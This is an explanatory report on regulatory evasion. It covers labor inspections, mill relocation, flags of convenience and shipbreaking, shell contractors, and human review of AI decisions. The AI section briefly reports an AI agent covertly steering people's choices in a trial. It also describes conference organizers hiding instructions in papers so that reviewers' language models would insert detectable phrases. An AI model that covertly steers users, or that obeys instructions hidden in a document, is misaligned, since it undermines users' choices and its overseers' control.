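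These employment records cover only formal contracts, so some of the missing hires may have worked off the books. The firms' existing workers mostly did not, since they were slightly more likely than similar workers elsewhere to have a formal job six months after the inspection, and about equally likely after three years. But there is no way to track the people the firms would otherwise have hired. At workplaces fined for informal employment, formal employment even rose slightly, largely because they registered people who already worked there.

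*Increasing the Cost of Informal Employment* (Samaniego de la Parra and Fernández Bujanda, 2024) studies more than 480,000 inspections in Mexico. The inspections were random, so inspectors' hunches about where to find violations can't explain the results. The paper combines official records with household surveys, which include people whom registered firms employ informally. After an inspection, these workers were temporarily more likely to receive a formal job at the same firm, but also more likely to leave that firm. Formal employment at the inspected firms remained lower. A worker who leaves may find a formal job elsewhere or go to a workshop that no inspector visits, and only the second would be leakage.

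Informal work can also cushion a downturn. *Enforcement of Labor Regulation and the Labor Market Effects of Trade* (Ponczek and Ulyssea, 2021) studies Brazilian regions that faced foreign competition after the country opened to trade. Where enforcement was strict, fewer people ended up in informal work, but more lost their jobs and more formal factories closed.

### When inspecting visible firms enlarges the hidden part

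Inspectors can most easily visit large, registered firms near their offices. In Brazil, a workplace's size, staff turnover and distance from the nearest labor office all strongly predicted whether inspectors visited it. Inspecting the firms that are easiest to reach makes it riskier to break the law openly, but not in secret.

Suppose a firm can comply with a rule at a cost of 8, violate it openly and face an expected penalty of 2, or move the work to an unregistered workshop. Moving also has costs, such as losing customers who require invoices. At first, open violation is cheapest. If more inspections raise the expected penalty to 12, the cheapest option is to move the work if that costs less than 8, and otherwise to comply.

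| Cost of hiding | Inspectors visit only registered firms | Some visits go to unregistered workshops, adding 4 to the cost of hiding |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Firm complies at 8 | Firm complies at 8 |
| 5 | Firm hides at 5 | Firm complies at 8, because hiding now costs 9 |

Inspecting visible firms therefore increases hidden work when hiding costs less than complying. As with the move into homes, this is more likely in sewing than in trades that need a large plant. It is less likely where informal workers are already inside registered firms, as many were in Mexico. The comparison of Brazilian towns is the best evidence here on the net effect, because it used census answers about people's jobs, which cover informal workers too. It suggests that more inspection reduced informal work overall, though some informal workers may have ended up without a job.

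### Choosing a threshold

A low threshold can leave inspectors with too many firms to cover, as in Britain after 1871. Suppose a region has 1,000 firms with 20 or more workers and 9,000 smaller ones, and inspectors can make 500 visits a year. If the rule starts at 20 workers, each covered firm has a one-in-two chance of a visit. If it covers all 10,000 firms and inspectors choose at random, the chance falls to one in 20. With a fine of 1,000, the expected penalty drops from 500 to 50, so a firm that would have to spend 100 to comply can expect to save money by breaking the law.

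A high threshold is easier to enforce but gives more firms a reason to stay small or split. A legislature can reduce that incentive by raising duties gradually as firms grow. In the example of the firm of 19, the owner could pay 50 only for each worker above the nineteenth, so hiring the twentieth would still add 150 to profit. This works for payments such as insurance contributions, but not for protections such as fire exits, which can't be provided for one worker at a time. Basic safety rules and bans, such as India's ban on child labor, are better applied to firms of every size. The higher thresholds are better kept for committees, reports and other duties that small firms would struggle to afford.

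Brazil instead makes the penalty gradual. According to Lira and colleagues, firms with up to ten employees can correct most violations between a first and a second visit, but this grace period doesn't cover failure to register a worker. This is fairer to owners who didn't know the rule, but it lets owners who did know it put off complying until the first visit. If a small firm has a 5 percent chance of a visit each year, the first one will come after about 20 years on average.

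Whatever threshold a law sets, it should define a firm's size in a way that is hard to evade. It can add together the workers of all firms with the same owner, wherever they are. Britain's fifty-worker threshold of 1867 did this only within one town or parish. The law can also count contract workers along with direct employees, and use average employment over the past year, as the Indian layoff law did, so that an owner can't escape by dismissing two people the week before an inspection. These measures still miss workers who aren't on the payroll, so inspectors also need records that the owner doesn't write, such as electricity bills and the workers' own accounts of who was there.

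## Work moved abroad, to another flag or to a shell company

A limit that applies in only one country gives businesses a reason to move work abroad, much as a size threshold gives firms a reason to stay small. Sometimes changing a registration is enough. A shipowner can put a ship under another country's law by changing its flag, and a contractor can avoid paying wages it owes by closing one company and opening another.

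### Cotton mills that moved south

The Dwight Manufacturing Company made cotton cloth in Chicopee, Massachusetts. In 1896 it became one of the first New England textile companies to open a mill in the South, and in 1927 it closed its Massachusetts operations, according to *A Common Thread* (University of Georgia Press).

Massachusetts limited women and children to 60 hours of factory work a week from 1874, and to 58 from 1892. Alabama passed an eight-hour limit for young children in 1887 but repealed it in 1894 to win the Dwight mill. Southern promoters advertised the region as an alternative to states that restricted hours, night work and child labor, as the history site Bunk recounts.

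But Dwight had other reasons to move, including labor militancy and competition from southern mills. The Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Textile Industry in Alabama* adds low wages and affordable land. The history blog Lawyers, Guns & Money (2014) reports that Chicopee had about 2,000 unionized textile workers by 1903, but the Alabama mill had already been open for seven years by then.

To separate these causes, suppose a northern mill runs 58 hours a week, while a southern one runs 66 and pays a third less per hour. Both mills use the same machines, and each worker produces the same amount per hour.

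| Cost of a batch of cloth | Northern mill | Southern mill | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton and other materials | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| Wages | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| Machinery and buildings | 300 | 264 | 36 |
| Total | 1,000 | 864 | 136 |

The longer week spreads the cost of the machinery over 14 percent more cloth, which saves 36, about a quarter of the total. If the northern state repealed its hours law, the company would still save 100 by moving. This division isn't exact, because southern mills employed many children, who competed with adults and held down their pay. A child labor law in the South would therefore have narrowed the wage gap too.

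Machinery also gave the South an advantage. Its newer mills could install ring spindles and automatic looms, which workers with little experience could run. According to NCpedia, an encyclopedia of North Carolina, the more efficient southern mills took markets from increasingly obsolete New England factories. Steam and electricity had meanwhile made New England's waterfalls less valuable as a source of power.

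Limits on hours and child labor do not seem to have been the main cause, because New England mills kept closing into the 1950s, after the laws had converged. The cotton industry's 1933 code set a 40-hour week and a minimum age of 16 in both regions, and a federal law set national standards from 1938. One important difference in labor law remained, as *The Deindustrialization of New England* describes, because southern states passed "right to work" laws that weakened unions. Dwight's Alabama mill closed in 1959 under competition from foreign producers, which American laws on hours did not cover.

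### Clothing factories overseas

American clothing manufacturers employed about 900,000 people in 1990 and fewer than 100,000 by the early 2020s. Labor law can explain only a little of this decline. A full-time worker on the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour earns about $1,257 a month, while the minimum in Bangladesh's garment industry was $68 a month after a 2013 increase. Repealing every safety rule in American sewing shops would not have closed that gap. Trade policy also mattered, because until 2005 rich countries limited clothing imports with quotas for each exporting country.

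Labor standards should matter more when a buyer is choosing between two poor countries with similar wages. Economists Ann Harrison and Jason Scorse studied such a case in Indonesia, where activists in the 1990s campaigned against conditions at suppliers to Nike, Adidas and Reebok. In a 2010 article, they compared foreign-owned and exporting plants in the targeted industries and districts with other plants. Wages at the targeted plants rose sharply. Profits and investment fell, and small plants became more likely to close, but they found no significant loss of employment. In an earlier draft, they found that the national minimum wage, which had also risen steeply, did reduce employment among unskilled workers.

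Broader studies have also found little movement of work to countries with weak labor standards. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, reported in 1996 that weak standards did not lead countries to export more. In 2002 the economist David Kucera found no solid evidence that countries with weak standards attracted more foreign investment. These comparisons are hard to interpret because countries that protect workers often have better ports, courts and schools, and investors may accept stricter labor law to get them.

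Governments may also weaken their standards before any factory leaves, which a count of factory relocations would miss. Ronald Davies and Krishna Vadlamannati found in 2013 that when labor standards fell in other countries, a country's own tended to fall as well, mostly in practice rather than in law.

### Import bans that follow the product

A country that can't inspect a foreign factory can still refuse its goods. American law has barred imports made with forced labor since 1930, but for most of that time officials needed evidence about the particular goods, and a manufacturer could hide their origin by sending material through another country.

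The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, in force since June 2022, addresses this rerouting. US Customs presumes that forced labor was involved in any goods made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, in western China, or by a listed company. An importer has to rebut that presumption with clear and convincing evidence, or show that the goods have no connection with Xinjiang or a listed company. The presumption therefore still applies to shirts sewn in Vietnam from Xinjiang cotton. In the law's first years, the shipments Customs stopped from Malaysia and from Vietnam were each worth more than those from China. This suggests officials were looking beyond the country on the label, though the figures don't show how much they missed.

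Manufacturers can also comply by supplying different customers from different factories. Suppose a company has ten factories, four of which use material from Xinjiang, and American buyers need the output of three. The company can supply those buyers from the six other factories and sell the rest of its output elsewhere. American imports then contain no material from Xinjiang, but Xinjiang produces as much as before. Researchers at Sheffield Hallam University reported in 2023 that some solar manufacturers had set up separate supply chains in this way.

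From December 14, 2027, the EU's forced labor regulation will ban the sale in the EU, and export from it, of products made with forced labor anywhere, leaving fewer places to sell such goods. The regulation contains no presumption that goods from a particular region were made with forced labor, so authorities will have to establish it in each case, although they may rely on the available facts if a company or government refuses to cooperate. Neither law would stop a company from moving production to a country with longer legal hours.

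### How a ship changes its law

The country whose flag a ship flies sets most of the rules on board, including those on crew and safety. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a "genuine link" between the ship and that country but does not define the term. Open registers accept foreign-owned ships and impose few nationality requirements. To use one, an owner typically forms a company to hold the ship, pays the registry's fees, and has a private survey organization certify the ship. A business in a third country may run the registry, as a company in Virginia does for Liberia.

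A Greek owner can hold a ship through a Liberian company and hire a Filipino crew. Greek rules on the crew's nationality, pay and social insurance then don't apply, though an international treaty, the Maritime Labour Convention, sets minimum conditions. The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF, 2026) traces the system to an American shipping line that used Panama's flag in the 1920s to get around Prohibition.

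On January 1, 2025, ships flying a foreign flag made up 70 percent of the world's cargo capacity, according to the *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025) from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency. For Greek owners the share was 88 percent. A year later, Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together registered about 45 percent of world capacity, according to UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026). Not every foreign flag is an open register. ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag* puts the ten largest open registers at 55 percent of capacity. The ITF estimates the open-register share at only about 30 percent because it counts ships, many of them small, instead of capacity.

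The worst consequence for crews is abandonment, in which an owner stops paying them or refuses to send them home. The ITF counted 6,223 abandoned seafarers on 410 ships in 2025, and 337 of those ships flew what it calls flags of convenience. If such flags cover 30,000 of the world's 100,000 merchant ships, about 1.1 percent of ships under them were abandoned, compared with 0.1 percent under other flags. Owners who are close to bankruptcy may choose cheap flags, so the flag may not cause the difference.

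The average also hides large differences between registers. Panama had the most abandonments, but it also has thousands of ships, so the table divides the ITF's counts by UNCTAD's fleet figures.

| Flag | Ships in January 2025 | Ships abandoned in 2025 | Share abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberia | 5,562 | 17 | 0.3% |
| Panama | 8,572 | 68 | 0.8% |
| Palau | 565 | 21 | 3.7% |

Shipowners make a similar point. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that their association scores flags on 19 criteria, such as inspection results and treaties ratified, and that the five largest open registers have at most one negative mark each. This is a fair defense against the charge that all open registers neglect safety, but not against the complaint about pay, because a register can meet every international minimum and still let shipowners avoid their own country's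 higher standards.

### Port inspections and union agreements

A ship that changes its flag still has to enter ports, where inspectors check it against international rules and can detain it until its owner fixes the faults. The Paris MoU (2026), an arrangement among 27 mostly European countries, describes these inspections as a way to enforce the rules when the owner and the flag state have failed to. Its members carried out 16,474 inspections in 2025, detained 688 ships and banned 19, according to Human Rights at Sea. That is a detention rate of about 4 percent. Over three years, the rate was 23 percent for ships flagged in Comoros and 32 percent for those flagged in Cameroon, based on the counts in the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

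The evidence that inspections make shipping safer is suggestive at best. The Tokyo MOU, the corresponding body for Asia and the Pacific, credits them with a falling casualty rate, which it says correlates strongly with the detention rate (*Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*). Better ships and navigation could also have reduced casualties, and the Tokyo MOU complained that the number of under-performing ships had risen for three years. Inspectors enforce only the international minimum. They can make an owner provide medical care or a proper employment contract, but they can't make the owner of a Liberian-flagged ship pay Greek wages.

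Union agreements can go further. The ITF has campaigned against flags of convenience since 1948, and its leverage comes partly from dockworkers who may refuse to handle a ship without an agreement. At the end of 2025 its agreements covered 412,350 seafarers (ITF yearly bulletin, 2026), roughly a fifth of the world's merchant seafarers. The largest set of agreements gave more than 250,000 of them a 6 percent raise over two years (MarineLink, *250,000 Seafarers Have Pay Boosted by 6%*).

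In 2025, ITF inspectors recovered about $7,800 in owed wages per inspection on flag-of-convenience ships without an agreement and about $2,700 on those with one. Agreements may well reduce unpaid wages, but responsible owners are also more likely to sign them, and inspectors presumably go where crews complain. The abandoned crews recovered $16.5 million of the $25.8 million they were owed.

Another approach is to withhold workers. In September 2025 India told recruitment agencies to stop supplying Indian crew to 86 ships linked to repeated abandonment. A ship keeps its identification number when it changes its name or flag, so it can still be identified on a blacklist, but the owner can still hire from another country.

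### One ship's last voyage

Changing flags matters most at the end of a ship's life. The usual sale to a South Asian scrapyard goes as follows:

1. The owner sells the ship to a cash buyer, a trader that pays at once and resells it to a yard. Maritime Professional's *Shipbreaking Practices in 2015 Reveal Appalling Record* described this as the normal route to South Asian yards.
2. The buyer puts the ship in a shell company that owns nothing else, so anyone with a claim against the company finds no other assets.
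3. The company registers the ship under a cheap flag for its last voyage.
4. A crew runs the ship onto a tidal beach, where workers cut it up.

The gas carrier *Seapeak Asia* belonged to Seapeak, a shipping company controlled by an American private equity firm. The ship switched from Spain's flag to the Bahamas' in September 2025, and to that of St Kitts and Nevis in December, according to *Platform publishes list of ships dismantled worldwide in 2025* (2026) by the NGO Shipbreaking Platform, a campaign group. By January 2026 it lay on a beach in Chattogram, Bangladesh. Local sources told the Platform that the ship had struck and killed two workers as it came ashore at night. The Platform named no cash buyer in this sale but thought the flag changes looked designed to evade the EU Ship Recycling Regulation.

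That Regulation requires owners of ships with an EU flag to scrap them at yards on an approved list, which includes none in South Asia. It covers only ships that have an EU flag on the day they go for scrap, and an owner can change the flag with some paperwork. South Asian yards pay owners up to €3 million more per ship, according to PortNews, partly because the yards don't bear the cost of protecting workers and the coast.

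The Platform counted 321 ships scrapped worldwide in 2025. South Asia took 214 of them, representing 85 percent of the tonnage. India received 111 and Bangladesh 88, according to The Financial Express' *Bangladesh loses top spot in global shipbreaking* (2026). At least 11 workers died in the region's yards that year and 62 were injured.

### How far owners avoided the EU rule

In 2023 about 13 percent of the world's fleet flew an EU flag, but less than 7 percent of the ships that reached scrapyards did, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2025)52* (2025). If EU-flagged ships had been scrapped at the same rate as others, their share would have been nearly twice as large.

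Some of the missing ships did not evade the rule. Owners in rich countries often sell middle-aged ships, and the new owners may change the flag for ordinary commercial reasons. *A Growing, Aging Global Fleet Faces a New Era of Shipping Disruption* (Schuler, 2026) reported that at the start of 2026, ships over 20 years old made up 11.5 percent of capacity in developed economies and 18.3 percent in developing ones. But the Commission had no doubt that last-minute reflagging had considerably undermined the Regulation, and it noted that shipowners had not suffered the expected losses, partly because they had avoided the rule. The leakage ratio is 1 for ships that owners reflag only to beach them.

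Penalties have been too small to change this. Norway's economic crime unit fined Altera Infrastructure 8 million kroner (roughly €700,000) for beaching two ships in India, according to the NGO Shipbreaking Platform's *The Toxic Tide*. If beaching had brought in an extra €3 million per ship, the fine would have taken about an eighth of the gain. EU countries can now also prosecute illegal reflagging, according to the European Commission. But prosecutors still have to prove when the owner decided to scrap the ship.

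The Commission has discussed two ways to change whom the rule covers. One would apply it to the ship's beneficial owner, the person or company that controls and profits from the ship. The other would require every ship that calls at an EU port to hold a recycling license, whatever its flag. Fees would build up a fund to cover the difference in scrap prices if the ship goes to an approved yard. To cover €3 million over 25 years, a ship would need to pay about €120,000 a year before interest. The fund would have to stay with the ship when it was sold, or each owner would have a reason to leave the problem to the next.

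The Hong Kong Convention, in force since June 2025, sets rules for the scrapyards themselves. A ship can't escape these rules by changing its flag, but they set a lower standard and permit beaching. *Seapeak Asia* went to a yard authorized under the convention.

### Companies that close and reopen

A garment or construction contractor can limit what workers are able to recover, much as a single-ship company does. The contractor rents its premises, leases its machines and keeps little money in the company. When workers win a claim for unpaid wages, the owner closes the company and opens another, often in the same building with the same customers. The workers' judgment is valid, but they can't collect because the old company has no assets.

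Researchers at UCLA and the National Employment Law Project found in 2013 that only 17 percent of California workers who had won judgments for unpaid wages in the previous few years had collected anything. Many of the companies that owed them money no longer legally existed, though some may have simply failed rather than closed to avoid paying.

Successor liability makes a new company pay the debts of the one it replaces. California introduced it for garment manufacturers in 1999 and extended a version to all employers from 2021. The garment law applies if the new firm uses substantially the same premises or workforce to make the same products for the same kind of customers. It also applies if the firms share owners or management, if a manager who controlled pay at the old firm works at the new one, or if the new owner is a close relative of the old one. A company's workforce, customers and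 family ties are much harder to change than its name.

The law could make an honest buyer who takes over a failed workshop and keeps its staff liable for the old owner's unpaid wages. A public list of unpaid wage judgments would let the buyer check for such debts before the sale and deduct them from the price. Nobody seems to have measured how much more workers have collected under these laws. A worker also still has to find the new company and prove its connection to the old one. A bond avoids that difficulty because the employer provides the money in advance. California requires most car washes to post a $150,000 bond.

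### Letterbox firms and ownership registers

A letterbox firm is a shell company that employs workers on paper in one country while they work in another. Under EU law, an employer can post workers abroad temporarily and keep them in the home country's social insurance system. The workers must receive the host country's pay, but social insurance contributions at home can be much lower. The saving is legitimate if the firm really does business in its home country.

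AFMB, a company in Cyprus, signed employment contracts with truck drivers who lived in the Netherlands and drove for Dutch haulage firms. It argued that Cypriot insurance applied. In 2020 the EU Court of Justice ruled that the employer was the firm that had actual authority over the drivers, bore the cost of their wages and could in practice dismiss them, even if their contracts were with another company. Under a 2014 EU directive, labor inspectors should similarly look at where a firm has offices, pays tax, recruits and earns its money.

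Inspectors in the host country often can't see those facts. They depend on the authorities where the firm is registered, which may answer slowly and have little reason to give up the firm's contributions. An insurance certificate from the home country generally binds the host country until the home authority withdraws it, and by then the building may be finished and the letterbox firm closed.

Ownership registers are meant to show who is behind such companies, with mixed results. Britain opened a public register in 2016 but for years published companies' filings without checking them, and required identity checks only from November 2025. The EU Court of Justice ended general public access to the EU's registers in 2022 on privacy grounds. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from reporting their owners to a federal register. For ships, a committee of the International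 Maritime Organization approved the first global guidelines against abuse of registries in April 2026, according to CNSS's *Cracking Down on Maritime Fraud and Flag Abuse!* (2026), but guidelines don't bind the registries that profit from lax checks.

A register helps most when it tracks people from one company to the next. Australia gives every company director a permanent identification number, so an investigator can see that the director of a new building firm also ran three others that closed owing wages. An owner can get around this by appointing a cousin or a paid stand-in as director, which is why California's garment law also takes into account relatives and who manages the workers.

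## Limits on AI delegation: contractors and nominal human review

A limit on AI delegation can be easier to evade than a factory law or the rules that come with a ship's flag, because a loan officer, for example, may only have to move the forbidden work to another window on the same screen.

### Why anyone would want a limit

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that companies and governments could hand so much to AI that people lose their influence over both, even if no AI system tries to seize power. In their account, if AI makes faster and better decisions about investments or suppliers, a firm that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that doesn't, so firms may delegate more than they would if they decided together. They also argued that governments and companies now serve people partly because they depend on human workers, taxpayers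 and officials, and would depend on them less as AI took over the work.

Suppose two lenders each earn 10 a year while their staff decide every loan. If one hands the decisions to AI, it earns 12 and the other earns 7. If both do, competition forces them to pass the savings on to borrowers, and each earns 9. Each lender does better by delegating, whatever the other does, but both would earn more if a limit kept them both from delegating. Many American manufacturers supported the home work bans of the 1930s for a similar reason.

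This alone doesn't justify a limit, because the borrowers in the example gain from cheaper loans. The case for one depends on harm to other people, such as applicants who can't get anyone to listen to them, or on the wider loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A limit also has disadvantages for the public. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) points out that AI advice can improve poor decisions and help people who can't afford a professional.

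Kulveit and colleagues list mandatory human oversight of critical decisions as a possible remedy, but they expect such rules to be mostly stopgaps. A company gains more by getting around a limit when that limit sacrifices more value.

### Rules that already reserve decisions for people

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law, sets stricter rules for riskier systems. From December 2027, when software identifies someone at a distance, for instance by matching a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately verify the match before anyone acts on it. But the rule, which the European Commission has published online as *Article 14*, includes an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where the double check is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law. Authorities in these areas are likely to be among the main users of such software.

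The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers many more decisions, but less strictly. Since 2018 it has given people a right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affect them, such as loan refusals, if those decisions are based solely on automated processing. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorizes it or the person explicitly consents. The word "solely" limits the rule's coverage, so a decision in which a person plays a real part falls outside it.

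A California law in force since January 2025 lets only a doctor or another qualified health professional deny care as medically unnecessary, though insurers may still use AI to approve care. The law covers state-regulated health plans and insurers, including those that work through an outside firm. It doesn't cover plans in which employers pay their workers' medical costs directly, because federal law governs those plans.

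AI companies have been vaguer about which of their own decisions they will reserve for humans. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic was considering human approval for certain decisions in AI research but had not said which ones.

### A rule for loan refusals

Suppose a law lets a lender refuse a loan only if a member of its staff has made the decision. What the law covers depends on the words "lender", "refuse" and "decision". A lender hasn't refused a loan if it offers one at a rate nobody would accept, or if the person's application never reached it.

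| How AI could still decide | What the rule does about it | Labor counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| An outside firm screens applicants with AI and passes on only those it favors | Probably nothing, because the firm is not a lender and the lender refuses nobody | Retailers that bought clothes through an intermediary and so fell outside California's first wage guarantee |
| An employee approves the AI's refusals unread | Depends on whether approval counts as a decision | Home workers who held exemption certificates and passed work to their neighbors |
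| An employee secretly follows the answer of an unapproved chatbot | Forbids it, but the lender's records show a human decision | Factories that sent orders to unauthorized workshops |

The outside firm's screening is leakage if the lender uses the firm because of the rule. Secret use of the chatbot is a hidden violation. Approval without reading is nominal human review, which is lawful if the rule requires only a signature but a violation if the rule requires a judgment.

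The lender has a strong incentive to let staff approve refusals unread, because this requires no new premises or contractor. Suppose it refuses 10,000 applications a year and its staff cost $40 an hour. A real fifteen-minute review costs $10, while a thirty-second glance costs about 33 cents. The lender saves $9.67 per refusal, or nearly $97,000 a year. If a regulator examines one refusal in 1,000 and always recognizes an unread one, each fine would have to exceed $9,670 to remove the saving.

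Unread approvals also make the leakage ratio look too low. Suppose AI made all 10,000 of a lender's refusals before the rule and would have continued to do so without it. Afterward, staff decide 3,000 themselves and approve 5,000 AI refusals unread, while an outside firm uses AI to make the other 2,000. AI decisions have fallen by 5,000 at the lender and risen by 2,000 outside it, so the ratio is 0.4. But the lender's records attribute all 8,000 of its refusals to people, so the fall appears to be 10,000 and the ratio 0.2. Factory owners who hid children from inspectors lowered the measured ratio in the same way.

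### Contractors and employees who did not mention AI

In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte delivered a report to Australia's employment department for about A$440,000. The report reviewed a computer system that helps penalize job seekers who miss their obligations. A university researcher noticed that the report cited works that didn't exist, and it also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte disclosed in a corrected version that it had used a language model, which the original had not mentioned, and repaid the last installment of its fee.

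*Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes a similar problem in a Canadian province's plan for easing a shortage of nurses and doctors, which attributed several fake studies to real researchers. Deloitte said it had used AI only to support a small number of citations. *Watchdog says it can't investigate Deloitte over use of AI* (Brake, 2026) reports that Deloitte had also helped write the government's response to the press investigation. In October 2026, Western Australia asked Deloitte for a refund on an AI-aided university report with fake references and wrong sums, according to *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026).

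These cases show that a government can buy AI work without knowing it. They aren't evidence of leakage, because no rule seems to have reserved the work for people. The Australian and Canadian cases were discovered through false references, much as labels in the ashes linked the Tazreen factory to its buyers. A contractor that checked its references might have escaped notice, so the known cases don't show how common the practice is.

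There are better estimates for people who do small paid tasks online, such as answering surveys. In 2023 Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues asked such workers to summarize a text and estimated that about 30 percent used a language model when not told to avoid it. Asking them not to use one and making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut that share by about half. A prohibition therefore had some effect even with little enforcement, but many people ignored it.

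Some peer reviewers, the researchers who judge papers before publication, have also broken such rules. In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning banned some of its reviewers from using language models. Its organizers hid instructions in the papers for a model to insert particular phrases into the review. They caught about 500 reviewers and rejected nearly as many papers that those reviewers had submitted. This method only caught reviewers who gave a model the whole file and kept its wording, so others who broke the ban presumably went undetected.

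Surveys suggest that unapproved AI use at work is common. The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries for a 2025 report. Almost half of the employees who used AI at work said they had used it in ways that broke company policy. Microsoft, which sells approved tools to employers, reported the same year that 71 percent of the British employees it surveyed had used unapproved consumer AI at work.

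These figures count drafting an email together with much more consequential uses, so they can't show how often employees let AI make decisions they were supposed to make themselves. Some employees may also have had no approved tool. Supplying one would give them less reason to use AI secretly, and more of their AI use would appear in the employer's records.

### When a person signs without reading

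Many American states required a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refused it on medical grounds. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too little time to assess a patient's file. A fairly simple program had picked out the claims. Cigna described the process as a routine check of billing codes.

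Managers can cause reviewers to approve work without reading it by setting targets. The European Union's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) describes Robodebt, an Australian system that calculated welfare debts from tax data between 2016 and 2019. Employees were formally responsible for checking the debt notices, but many processed them without proper review because managers put volume ahead of accuracy.

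A high rate of agreement with the software is weaker evidence. The report cites an audit that found police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95 percent of cases. Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. A careful officer who corrects only those 50 agrees with it 95 percent of the time. A careless officer who overrides 50 cases at random has the same rate of agreement but corrects only two or three of the mistakes.

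Reading the file may not be enough either. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) draws on a distinction in economics between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information. A loan officer who carefully reads an AI system's summary but never sees the applicant's bank statements has little real authority. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* cites a trial in which, 86 percent of the time, people chose the option their AI agent was covertly promoting.

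Even genuine human decisions are not necessarily fairer. The European Union report describes an experiment on hiring and lending with 1,400 professionals. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system that was not. The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A legislature that wants fairer loans would therefore need to do more than require staff to make the decisions.

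### Adding a person to avoid an AI law

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) considers whether a company could escape the AI Act altogether by adding a human "veneer" to its system. The Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to operate with some autonomy. If software only gives advice and an employee takes every action, the company might argue that the software has no autonomy. The public might be no safer, because people tend to rely too heavily on AI advice.

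This argument would probably fail for a lender, because the Act's definition explicitly includes systems that produce recommendations. Companies may find another exemption more useful. The Act treats AI systems in certain listed fields as high-risk, but exempts those that do only preparatory work or otherwise have no material influence on the decision. The exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile people, so most credit scoring probably doesn't qualify.

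Most of the cases Yew and colleagues discuss are hypothetical. They acknowledge that little avoidance of the Act had been documented when they wrote, and they borrow many of their examples from other areas of law.

Since 2023, New York City has required employers to publish a bias audit if they use software that replaces or substantially assists human discretion in hiring. The city's rules apply this only to software whose output is the only factor, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules a person's conclusion. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. An employer could avoid the requirement by concluding that its recruiters had enough discretion, but the researchers could not tell how many had done so and how many did not use such software.

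### Making the lender answer for the outside firm

A legislature could extend the loan rule to every refusal in the lending process, whoever makes it. The lender would then be responsible for the screening firm, just as some labor laws make a giver-out responsible for its outworkers.

European judges have already moved in this direction. In 2023 the EU Court of Justice considered the case of a woman whose bank had refused her a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the bank her score. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA could have denied making any decision, and the bank could not have explained the score.

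Liability still depends on someone making a claim. An applicant knows that the lender turned her down, but usually not whether an employee read her file. Suppose an unlawful refusal entitles her to $500, and one such applicant in 100 claims it. The lender then expects to pay $5 per unlawful refusal, less than the $9.67 it saves.

Disclosure clauses could help the buyer detect AI use earlier, but only if they require specific information. If every consultant adds a sentence saying that AI may have assisted with the work, the buyer learns nothing. A stronger clause would require the contractor to list the tasks it gave to AI, keep the source behind each finding and hold its subcontractors to the same terms. It could also entitle the buyer to a full refund for undisclosed use, whereas in the Australian case Deloitte kept most of its fee.

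### What the amended AI Act requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 and postponed the duties for systems in the listed high-risk fields until December 2, 2027. Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists credit scoring as one of these fields. The company that develops a system, called the provider, must design it so that people can understand and override it. A lender that uses the system is the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the lender to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to tell applicants that it uses the system.

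None of these duties requires a person to decide each refusal. The Act would make the invented rule easier to enforce but does not replace it. The amendment also weakened a separate duty to train staff. Companies must now take measures to support their employees' knowledge of AI, but need not guarantee any particular level.

The Act also exempts a private lender's system that is in use before the deadline, unless its design later changes significantly. Lenders therefore have a reason to install a system early and put off improving it.

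Another boundary depends on the provider's own terms. If a lender turns a general AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider normally has to supply documentation and technical help. The amendment introduced fines for providers that fail to do so, but a provider can avoid both the duty and the fines by clearly specifying in its contract that nobody is to change its system in that way.

### Review times and repeat decisions

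A rule can easily set a minimum review time, but an employee can leave a file open without reading it. The minimum is more useful for checking staffing. At fifteen minutes per refusal, one person can review 32 in an eight-hour day, so 10,000 refusals take about 313 working days. A lender that assigns all of them to one employee can't be complying, and a regulator can establish this without opening a file.

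Longer reviews may not make staff more attentive if they have too many to do. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that frequent requests for approval can lead people to approve without really checking. The European Union report describes a safeguard from radiology, in which clinicians record their own judgment before they see the AI system's. This makes it much harder to approve without reading, but the lender would have to pay for a full human decision every time.

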